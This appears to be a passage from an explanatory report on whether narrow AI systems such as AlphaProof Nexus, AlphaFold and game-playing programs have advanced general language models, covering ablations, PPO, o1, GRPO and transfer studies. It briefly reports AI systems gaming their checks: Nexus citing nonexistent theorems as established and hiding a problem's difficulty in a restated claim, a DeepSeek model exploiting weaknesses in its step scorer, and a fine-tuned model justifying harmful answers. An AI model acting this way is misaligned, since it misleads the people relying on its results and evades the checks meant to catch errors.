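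Gómez-Serrano also noticed that AlphaEvolve did better when the prompt encouraged it, for example by telling it that it could do the task. He did not know why. AlphaEvolve gets such quirks from Gemini, along with its knowledge of mathematics and programming. AlphaFold takes no instructions in words, so encouragement could not affect it.

### AlphaProof Nexus and the Erdős problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, which combines the two approaches. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof sketch, which is a Lean file with gaps marked by the placeholder "sorry". Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a proof, so it can check the rest of the file, and Gemini uses the error messages to revise the sketch. In the full version of the system, Gemini can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof,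 a disproof or a failure message.

One of the problems it solved shows how the work divides. The problem involves two sets of numbers. The first contains all the whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and the second contains those that do so in base 4. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether the sums of a number from each set keep making up at least some fixed share, above zero, of the whole numbers as one counts upwards (in technical terms, whether the sums have positive lower density).

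Gemini guessed that the answer was no and wrote a proof sketch with four gaps. AlphaProof filled three of them in about ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. Gemini then split this gap into smaller claims, using the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4. After several more revisions, Gemini's plan made the remaining work manageable, and AlphaProof finished the proof in under three minutes.

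The full system, like AlphaEvolve, also uses a shared database of earlier attempts. But a proof is either complete or not, while one program can be slightly better than another, so Lean alone can't be used to rank unfinished sketches by how promising they are. The developers had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. They turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are used in chess, and chose which sketches to develop with a formula related to AlphaGo's.

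The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a very large number of open problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on all 353 formal statements available from a catalogue of these problems, and it solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. The nine solutions belong to seven numbered problems, because two problems had two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the main problem. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years.

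Unlike the Olympiad solutions, these are research results, but the success rates were about 2.5% and 9%. The cost of a few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem also excludes the 344 failed attempts. The researchers examined some of the failures and found that the system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved claim that restated the original in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other cases it relied on nonexistent theorems that it presented as established results. Lean prevented such sketches from passing as proofs.

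Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the question a mathematician meant to ask, so people still had to do this, and they sometimes supplied part of the answer. The system first solved the digit problem using an unintended meaning of "density", then solved it again after the researchers corrected the wording. It also settled a problem from Ben Green's list for real numbers, but Green explained that he had meant complex numbers. The researchers then found a likely counterexample numerically, and the system proved that it worked.

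### Removing or replacing Gemini

Researchers can find out how much each part of a system contributes by removing it and running the rest, which is called an ablation. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this with the nine Erdős problems. Their basic agent had only Gemini 3.1 Pro, a text-editing tool and feedback from Lean, without AlphaProof or the shared database. They also tried smaller Gemini models in the basic agent, and AlphaProof on its own.

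| System | Erdős problems solved, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Full system: Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and evolutionary search | 9 |
| Basic agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| Basic agent with Gemini 3.0 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 |
| AlphaProof alone | 0 |

The researchers chose problems that the full system had already solved, which favoured that system and makes the basic agent's result more impressive. The number of tries was comparable, since the basic agent made 100 independent attempts per problem and the full system made ten, each with ten copies of the prover.

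AlphaProof scored zero, but it might have solved something with a larger budget, since the researchers ran it in its tree-search mode, apparently without the days of training on variants that it used at the Olympiad. Still, the system kept all nine of its solutions when the specialised prover was removed, and lost all of them when a weaker model replaced the strong general one.

The specialised parts saved money on the digit problem and one other, where the full system was two to five times cheaper than the simpler versions. On the other four problems in the detailed comparison, it was only about half as cost-efficient as they were. AlphaProof accounted for a small share of the cost, about 60 dollars per problem, or 27.5 hours on one TPU chip.

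The basic agent's success surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues. When they planned the project, simple loops of this kind had done poorly on competition problems, so they built the more elaborate system, but the language models then improved. They expect that the full system's remaining advantage may shrink further, and they describe a shift from specially trained systems towards simple loops around general models.

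Later work gives this some support. *h1* (2026) describes another automated theorem prover and compares it with AlphaProof Nexus on six of the Erdős problems. The new prover found proofs for five. On the sixth, the digit problem, every attempt exceeded Lean's time limits. This was one of the two problems on which the full version of Nexus had a clear advantage, so specialised machinery may still matter for the hardest cases. But a time limit is a technical obstacle, and exceeding it doesn't show that the prover lacked the right mathematical idea.

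Without a language model, AlphaEvolve's evaluator would have nothing to evaluate. Programmers used evolutionary algorithms long before language models existed, but those algorithms changed code at random, and most random changes break a program. Gemini's changes are more useful because it has learned from code and mathematics that people wrote. Google DeepMind expects AlphaEvolve to improve as language models do, which seems likely given what happened with Nexus.

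These systems get better at their narrow tasks when general models improve. A new record by AlphaProof Nexus may simply mean that Google has a better version of Gemini. AlphaFold's records, by contrast, are almost no evidence of how good chatbots have become, because AlphaFold doesn't contain a language model.

### Three ways to be narrow

The word "narrow" covers three different arrangements here:

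| Arrangement | Where the skill comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | Training on one kind of task | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, AlphaGeometry 2 |
| Narrow system built on a general model | A general-purpose model, plus software that directs and checks it | AlphaEvolve, the full AlphaProof Nexus |
| General model used on a narrow task | A general-purpose model with ordinary tools | Gemini or a similar model with access to Lean |

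AlphaGeometry 2 is narrow, although its language model uses Gemini's design. Google DeepMind trained that model from scratch on artificial geometry problems, so it lacks what Gemini learned from human writing and can't answer questions about other subjects.

The 2024 version of AlphaProof is also mostly narrow. Its prover began as a pre-trained language model, but its weeks of reinforcement learning were all on formal mathematics, and it outputs only Lean proofs. Gemini separately translated the training problems and suggested answers at the Olympiad. Someone who copied the prover alone would have a strong theorem prover and little else, whereas running a copy of AlphaEvolve requires Gemini, which can also write essays and answer medical questions.

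It is harder to distinguish a narrow system built on a general model from a general model used on a narrow task. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an agent that attempts to prove or disprove conjectures from the same encyclopedia of sequences. The agent is a language model with a command line, a text editor and a way to check its remaining budget, with Lean and some standard mathematical software installed. Most programmers would consider this an ordinary setup for a coding assistant. Nexus's basic agent isn't much more complicated, and on the nine Erdős problems it solved as many as the full system. The difference between a narrow system and a general model used on a narrow task is therefore one of degree, and it depends on how much performance would remain without the special software.

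How narrow such a system is can also change while its software stays the same. The evolutionary search and the AlphaProof tool looked essential when simple loops performed badly, but a few months later they mostly affected the price. A system that is rightly called specialised when its developers design it may be just an expensive way of using a general model by the time they publish.

AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because its task isn't very narrow. Google DeepMind says it can work on any problem whose solution can be written as an algorithm and checked automatically. That includes problems in geometry and matrix multiplication, and Google has also used the system on its data centres, its chips and the training of Gemini. It can't work on problems whose solutions can't be scored reliably. AlphaEvolve is far broader than AlphaFold but much narrower than the Gemini models inside it, so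 the five degrees of generality that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose would suit it better than a choice between narrow and general.

Mathematics seems to be moving towards systems built on general models. Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus researchers works, says the strongest current systems for research mathematics, with or without Lean, are typically software built around leading general-purpose models. This is a participant's view, but it agrees with the ablations.

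Google DeepMind has kept the AlphaProof name but changed what it refers to. In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced AlphaProof Code, a set of agents that wrote more than three million lines of Lean proof about the messaging app Signal. The proofs cover the app's core cryptographic protections, down to individual processor instructions. Checking software this way is a narrow task, and Kohli and Chaudhuri credit Gemini with it in their title.

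## Have methods from narrow systems improved general models?

Some methods from narrow systems have improved general models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using an algorithm it had first tested on simulated robots and video games, and experience with poker led one of its researchers to push for language models that reason at length before they answer. AlphaGo's methods, especially its tree search and self-play, have been much harder to transfer. It is hard to say how much sooner general models improved because of this earlier work.

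A transfer is documented if the general model's developers say where the method came from. It is plausible if the timing, staff or design of the two systems suggests an unconfirmed link. Some supposed transfers are merely asserted, usually because the two systems look alike from outside.

### From poker to reasoning models

Before joining OpenAI, Noam Brown built poker programs, including Libratus, which played much better when it could compute for longer before each decision. According to VentureBeat, Brown told a conference that 20 seconds of computing improved play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview, he gave a range of 1,000 to 100,000 times for poker, the card game Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy. These are informal figures from a researcher describing his own work,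 but AlphaGo also suggests that more computing time helps. It took about 30 seconds per move, and Brown says it was noticeably worse than top human players if it had to move instantly.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off more carefully using Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and played 2,800 saved versions of them against each other. On the 9×9 board, he also varied the number of positions searched for each move, from 1 to 512.

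Jones found that every tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in test-time compute. A program with a tenth of the training could therefore play equally well by searching about 15 times as much on each move, and one with a hundredth would need to search about 225 times as much. This surprised Jones, who had expected search to require far less compute than training. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

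The exchange rate between training and search matters commercially because a developer pays for training once but for search every time someone uses the system. Extra search may therefore be worth paying for on a few hard problems but not on millions of easy ones. Jones measured the rate in only one game with simple rules, however, and there is no reason to expect the same number for language models. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later work which found that playing strength also rises predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. That work supports Jones's broader result but doesn't test the exchange rate.

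In 2023 language models still had no good equivalent of a Go program's search. Brown said on a podcast by the AI company Imbue (2023) that the methods for poker and Go had always been "relatively domain specific", and that a truly general way to use extra computation would "unlock a lot of potential". OpenAI released a model with such a method, o1, in September 2024. It writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to do this.

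Three of o1's developers describe how it came about in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Noam Brown had learned from games that extra computation before a decision helps a great deal, and he wanted to apply this to language models. The team discussed how to make a model notice its mistakes and try another approach. They decided to try letting it reason for longer, at least as a baseline, and the model began to backtrack and correct itself without any special mechanism. Hunter Lightman had spent much of his time at OpenAI on mathematics, where his team had built several specialised systems. He became convinced when a model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them.

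The transfer of the general idea from games is therefore documented, since a developer of o1 says that he brought it with him. No such transfer is documented for the technique, and Brown says that AlphaGo's kind of tree search suited Go but didn't even work in poker. The introduction to the same interview presents o1 as a merger of language models with "AlphaGo-style" reinforcement learning, which is true only in a loose sense and is best treated as an assertion. It is plausible at most that Jones's experiment influenced o1. Jared Kaplan, who had studied how language models improve with scale, suggested the trade-off test to Jones, so at least one prominent language-model researcher was interested in the question by 2021.

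Reasoning models also drew on earlier research on language models. In 2022 researchers showed that a language model solves more problems if the prompt leads it to write out intermediate steps, which they called chain-of-thought prompting. Others had a model answer the same question many times and took the most common answer. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) show that this voting raised the score of Minerva, a language model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a standard test, though the benefit levelled off before 100 answers per question. Both techniques use more computation on each question, and neither requires methods from Go or poker systems.

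### From video games to human feedback

The path from narrow systems to general models is easier to trace for reinforcement learning. A system learns from its own attempts, but after each update those attempts come from an outdated version of itself. Collecting new attempts for every small update is slow, and learning too much from old ones can ruin the system's performance. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed a compromise called PPO, which uses each batch of attempts for several updates but removes the incentive to move far from the version that produced them. Suppose the old version chose a successful action 10% of the time and the limit is a 20% relative change. Raising the probability above 12% then brings no further gain until the system collects new attempts.

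Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI soon made PPO its default reinforcement learning algorithm because it was easy to use and performed well, according to a statement quoted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). OpenAI then used a scaled-up version for OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2.

A few years later the company applied PPO to GPT-3. A language model trained only to predict text often continues a request instead of answering it, and no program can reliably score how helpful an answer is. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's solution, which had three steps:

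1. People wrote examples of good answers, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. The developers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of several answers people would prefer.
3. PPO adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT used a similar method. The transfer is documented because the developers named the algorithm and used it for much the same purpose as before, with a reward model in place of a game score.

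PPO supports the claim that narrow tasks are useful for developing methods, but it provides little evidence that superhuman performance on those tasks helps. Its inventors intended it as a general algorithm and used games and robots as convenient tests. They didn't need a system that beat the world's best players, and AlphaGo contributed nothing specific to it.

OpenAI Five might be a better example, since it showed that a fairly simple algorithm could master a complicated game with enough computation. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with setting the research direction and building an early training system to demonstrate the benefits of large-scale computing in reinforcement learning. The same lesson would have been useful when OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning for language models. The link is plausible, but the credits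 don't show how much of the software or experience the company reused.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and learning without examples

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method of a reasoning model in unusual detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero. The developers gave a pre-trained language model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it for correct final answers. Simple rules or a test suite checked the answers. A second reward depended only on whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the right format. The model learned to reason without any human-written reasoning examples at this stage of training.

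DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which simplifies PPO. PPO normally relies on a learned estimate of how well an attempt is likely to turn out, so that it can tell whether the result was better or worse than expected. GRPO makes several attempts at the same problem and compares them with one another. The score of attempt *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

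where r_i is its reward. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem. If 4 are correct and each earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 are correct, there is nothing to learn from the problem. A rare success counts for more than a common one, which helps the model pick up new approaches.

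R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also became longer, and it started to check its work and try alternatives. OpenAI's researchers had noticed the same behaviors in o1.

R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Zero in name and in learning from trial and a reliable verifier instead of from human examples. But AlphaGo Zero started from random play, while R1-Zero started from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, is a documented adaptation of PPO, but a direct influence from AlphaGo Zero's way of learning is only plausible.

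The results depend heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek first tried the method on two smaller general models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger models improved substantially. However, the same paper reports success with a third small model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which had 7 billion parameters but specialised in mathematics. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version its developers had trained in the usual way. Size may therefore matter less than whether the model can already solve some of the problems, since GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts at it fail.

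Brown similarly thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would have achieved almost nothing, because a model needs a certain level of ability before extra computation helps. The training method from games research was therefore useful only once language-model research had produced a capable enough model.

### Why AlphaGo's tree search didn't carry over

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo more directly, by reproducing AlphaGo Zero's cycle of search and training, but failed. The developers prompted the language model to divide its answers into separate reasoning steps. A tree search then looked for correct solutions, guided by a value model that estimated which partial answers were promising. The developers trained both models on the search results and repeated the process.

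The first difficulty was the number of possibilities. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and the finished R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of competition problems. That gives about 10^44,000 sequences, compared with roughly 10^360 in Go. Nearly all of them are nonsense that a trained model would never write, but the remaining space is still far larger than in Go and has no clear boundaries between moves. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.

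DeepSeek also struggled to train a good value model. Even a weak Go program can estimate the value of a position by playing it to the end many times and counting the wins. Judging whether half an argument will lead to a correct answer is much harder, because a promising start may contain an unnoticed error, and later steps may correct a bad start. An inaccurate value model misdirects the search at every step, and the network then learns from poor results. The developers had similar trouble with a model meant to score individual reasoning steps. They found it hard to define a step or check whether it was correct, and the language model learned to exploit weaknesses in the scorer.

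The failure is limited evidence against tree search. The developers state that it doesn't show that tree search can't produce good reasoning models, and they found that tree search can still improve answers after training if a good value model is available. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how R1 developed, notes that DeepSeek made the attempt early in the project, so it may not have tried tree search with its best models. Others are still working on the idea. *DeepSearch* (2025), for instance, proposes adding tree search to reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers.

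AlphaProof's tree search is the best counterexample, but it works on proofs in Lean, which have clearly defined steps. The method worked once the developers had put mathematics into a form similar enough to a board game, and most of what people ask a chatbot can't be put into that form.

Self-play has a different limitation, which appears outside two-player games like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Brown explains that in such games self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, which is what a Go player wants. In other settings, it can settle on behaviour that is safe against every opponent but not useful. A model that answers medical questions has no opponent. If it trained with a copy of itself, each could learn to give answers that the other rates highly without becoming more accurate. Brown warns that self-play of this kind in mathematics would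 produce strange behaviour.

### From AlphaProof to Gemini Deep Think

Google DeepMind seems a likely place for methods to transfer, because it develops both AlphaProof and Gemini. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a version of Gemini called Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. That was seven points more than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored together the year before. Unlike them, Deep Think read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the contestants' time limit.

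Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that Deep Think explores multiple solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers. The developers trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques on "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data", and gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and some general advice about Olympiad problems. Thang Luong said in Ars Technica's *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad* that earlier training had rewarded only correct final answers, which left gaps in the reasoning, whereas the new training used long worked solutions. The Olympiad material and advice were apparently not essential, since The Decoder reports that Vinay Ramasesh, a Google DeepMind researcher, said a Deep Think system without them could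 reach the same score.

Luong and Lockhart don't say that any of this came from AlphaProof. The theorem-proving data could include AlphaProof's proofs translated back into English, and the new techniques could draw on its training, but both could equally well come from elsewhere. Luong and Lockhart stress that the 2025 approach used only natural language, and they treat AlphaProof as a separate line of work that continues alongside it.

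Deep Think probably also draws on a third system that Google DeepMind tested at the 2024 Olympiad. That system was built on Gemini and worked in natural language, so the problems didn't have to be translated into Lean. The company said its results "showed great promise" but didn't publish a score. Luong led that work and then the 2025 effort, and several of the same people worked on both. Deep Think could therefore be mainly a continuation of this system, which got less attention than AlphaProof in 2024.

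It is plausible, but not documented, that AlphaProof contributed to the gold-medal version of Google's Deep Think. If it did, the contribution reached ordinary users fairly quickly. Google released a public version of Deep Think that it described as a "variation" of the gold-medal model, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

### Ideas that went the other way

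AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, which researchers first developed for machine translation. Attention connects words that are far apart in a sentence, and it does much the same for residues that are far apart in a protein chain. AlphaFold 3 likewise uses diffusion, a method that came from image generation.

Jones also borrowed from earlier research. Published work on how performance improves with scale had covered only language and images before he applied the same approach to a board game. AlphaProof relied on language research for its starting network and most of its training problems.

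The influence of general-model research on narrow systems is at least as well documented as the reverse, and in AlphaFold's case it seems more important. Most of AlphaFold 2's main network depends on attention, whereas game-playing systems contributed a general lesson about computation to o1.

Methods also move in both directions between narrow systems and general models, which makes it hard to credit a method to either one. Reinforcement learning went from games to language models, and AlphaProof then combined reinforcement learning with language models for mathematics. If AlphaProof's training turns out to have helped Gemini, part of the credit will belong to the language-model research that made AlphaProof possible.

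### Researchers who moved

People who train models know things that papers leave out, such as which settings make a training run collapse. Lightman says academic researchers who join OpenAI are often surprised by how much of the work is engineering. Such practical experience may help a new project more than any published algorithm.

Aja Huang has the best-documented path from narrow systems to general models. He co-wrote the original AlphaGo paper and, with Hubert and colleagues, the AlphaProof paper, and Luong and Lockhart list him among the main contributors to Gemini Deep Think's Olympiad result. Edward Lockhart, Lei Yu and Miklós Horváth are also credited on both AlphaProof and the 2025 Deep Think team, which Lockhart helped to lead.

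Some OpenAI researchers have also worked on both game-playing systems and reasoning in language models. Ilya Sutskever helped build the company's first Dota 2 training system, and Brown says that by 2021 Sutskever and others there were already working on using reinforcement learning to make language models reason. Brown himself worked on poker and Diplomacy systems before he worked on o1.

Some researchers who worked on narrow systems have founded AI companies. Ioannis Antonoglou worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero before he co-founded ReflectionAI. He discusses how to combine reinforcement learning and planning with language models in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to found an AI company in January 2026, according to Fortune's *AlphaGo* news page.

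Credits and careers show who worked where, but not what they contributed or whether their contributions depended on their earlier projects. Huang might have been just as valuable to Deep Think if he had spent the previous decade on machine translation. Brown's case is more informative because he describes what he brought from his earlier work. Lightman, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate Brown's contribution, confirms that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model reason for longer.

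### Would it have happened anyway?

Evidence that a general model uses a method from a narrow system doesn't show that the narrow system sped up general AI, because the method might have been developed anyway. Suppose o1 grew out of poker research, but OpenAI would otherwise have built an equivalent model six months later. The poker research would then have brought reasoning models forward by only six months. If another team would have released an equivalent model in the same month as o1, the poker research would have made no difference to the general frontier.

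The history of o1 suggests that the acceleration from narrow systems was fairly small. Brown recalls telling Sutskever over a meal in late 2021 that superintelligence was far off, because nobody had a general way to make language models reason. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought finding it might not be so hard. Brown later learned that OpenAI was already working on it. Chain-of-thought prompting arrived independently a few months after the meal. OpenAI had another reason to try reinforcement learning, because many of its researchers expected to run out of training data before computing power.

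But Brown says that those researchers were mostly interested in using data more efficiently, not in test-time compute. Clear signs of success came only around October or November 2023, after he had joined, and even then the staff disagreed about how much to invest. One colleague left for a competitor, believing that the new models weren't especially important. Someone with Brown's experience of games could easily have influenced the decision to invest, perhaps bringing it forward by several months. However, the main evidence for this is his own account, and people tend to remember how useful their own ideas were.

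Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, but the work spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months. These laboratories may have been close to the same discovery, or may have needed only to see that it was possible. Brown's story about his former colleague supports the second explanation, because the competitor changed its whole research agenda after OpenAI announced o1.

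DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B may support the first. DeepSeek chose this model, released in August 2024, because it couldn't have learned from the output of o1, which OpenAI released in September. The paper leaves unclear whether DeepSeek also ran the experiment before September. If it did, the company had found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason before OpenAI showed that the approach worked.

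The case for acceleration through AlphaProof is weaker. OpenAI also announced a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad, with a general-purpose model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Members of its team confirmed in a Scientific American interview that they had started preparing only a few months before the competition. OpenAI had no access to AlphaProof's unpublished training methods, although the silver-medal result in 2024 may have encouraged it to try. So even if AlphaProof helped Deep Think, general models would probably have reached this level in the same year without it.

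PPO also seems replaceable. DeepSeek did well with a simpler variant, and methods such as DPO train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. But these alternatives came later and were partly responses to PPO. Without PPO, which it already knew well, OpenAI might have needed longer to turn GPT-3 into a useful assistant.

Narrow successes can also slow general AI down. Brown says that reinforcement learning was fashionable from about 2015 to 2019, and that AlphaZero encouraged researchers to see learning from human data as impure. He thinks this is partly why most of the field overlooked the approach behind GPT for a while. AlphaGo, which was earlier and weaker than AlphaZero, started from human games much as language models start from human text, so it may have held the more useful lesson for general AI.

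## Does a lead in one domain turn into general ability?

A lead in one domain doesn't turn into general ability by itself. Training on mathematics or simple games can make a language model better at other things, but unlike AlphaZero and AlphaFold, such a model could already do a wide range of tasks. General-purpose models overtook the specialists in mathematics within about a year, but the newer systems whose developers claim to have overtaken AlphaFold 3 in protein structure prediction are also specialists.

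### Training on mathematics alone

To test for transfer, researchers train a model in one domain and measure its performance in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter language model that had completed only its pre-training. They gave copies of it the same mathematics problems but trained them differently. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means that it practised reproducing worked solutions, in this case correct ones written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning (RL), with a reward for each correct final answer. These are the average scores out of 100:

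| Type of test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

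Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both improved the model's mathematics, but SFT badly weakened other abilities. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after SFT, while the RL copy scored 70.0. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. They suggest that RL changes a model less because the model learns from its own attempts instead of another model's text. In the RL copy, the largest changes in word choice involved logical connectives such as "but" and "so". SFT also changed the use of many words unrelated to the task.

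The average overstates the gain in other reasoning, because most of it comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the RL copy's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The average gain on the other three tests was about 9.5 points. Huan and colleagues report a "transferability index", which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the relative gain in mathematics. A low starting score, like the one on ACPBench, inflates the relative gain. Recalculating the index from the published scores gives about 84% (the paper reports 79.6%), but only 15% without ACPBench.

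Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, ran a similar experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. RL on mathematics raised its average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, its score rose from 9.2 to 45.7. Random guessing would score about 10, and some of the SFT versions scored around 1. The low-scoring models were probably failing to give their answers in the expected form, and RL seems to have fixed this, since training on mathematics can't have taught law or biology. On two tests where the original model already scored between 30 and 45, the gains were 3.5 points and 0.1 points.

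Later work by Hou and colleagues also casts doubt on the contrast between RL and SFT. They point out that RL usually provides more data, since the model makes eight attempts at each problem in RL but trains on only one solution in SFT. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts, about 138,000, SFT transferred about as well as RL. SFT on their best mixture of solutions did better than RL, but 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so the SFT model was partly copying solutions found through RL.

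Transfer also depends on how long the model is trained. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the weak transfer when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base for a single pass through 20,000 worked solutions. Performance outside mathematics often dipped early in training and then recovered. After eight passes, the model's score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a graduate-level science test. The model also became more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after producing a justification in its reasoning.

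Training on mathematics can improve other kinds of reasoning, but the size of the gain depends on the data, the length of training and the tests. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports only limited gains outside mathematics, even with reinforcement learning. The main advantage of reinforcement learning there was that the model lost less of its existing abilities.

### Training on simple games

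Games are a stricter test of transfer, because noughts and crosses contains no algebra. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a miniature form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. Each model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received a reward only for the game's result. The researchers then gave the models eight reasoning tests, six of them in mathematics.

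| Model | Before games | After games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together. Liu and colleagues think the games taught general habits of reasoning. In poker, the model learned to work out the results of folding and calling separately, and it then split equations into cases in the same way. Late in training, this habit appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions they examined. Expected value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. These figures fit the explanation, but they don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

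The last two rows of the table matter most for the general frontier. Both models had substantial further training before playing any games, and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The DeepSeek model had already learned to reason at length, as the leading general models have. Models may mostly learn habits from games that they can also learn from other training.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text, on two tasks. It learned to play Snake, in which a growing snake collects apples without hitting anything, and to judge how far an object had turned between two pictures. Its average score rose from 47.7 to 50.6 on mathematics questions with images, from 44.8 to 57.1 on geometry, and from 54.9 to 81.7 on arithmetic and reasoning about simple 3D scenes. Its score for general visual ability hardly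 changed, from 72.4 to 72.2.

In a control experiment, RL on Snake with randomly chosen "correct" moves brought almost no improvement, so in the main experiment the model must have learned something from the game itself. In another control, SFT on the same Snake data lowered the mathematics score to 38.0 and the geometry score to 32.1. The prompts included some mathematical advice, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple, but most of the gain remained when Xie and colleagues left it out.

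Their comparison with models trained on mathematics deserves more caution. They report that the game-trained model beat one such model, MM-Eureka, by 28.7 points on geometry. MM-Eureka did slightly better than the game-trained model on one of the two geometry tests but scored only 3.8 on the other, where the original Qwen model scored 45.6. A drop that large looks more like a problem with the answer format than a lack of geometry skill.

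### Retesting the games

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared games with an equal amount of other reasoning practice, which Liu and colleagues hadn't done. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the three SPIRAL games against itself, and smaller models then learned from its written reasoning. Other copies of the smaller models learned from Qwen3-32B's solutions to logic, tracking and mathematics problems, with the same total amount of text.

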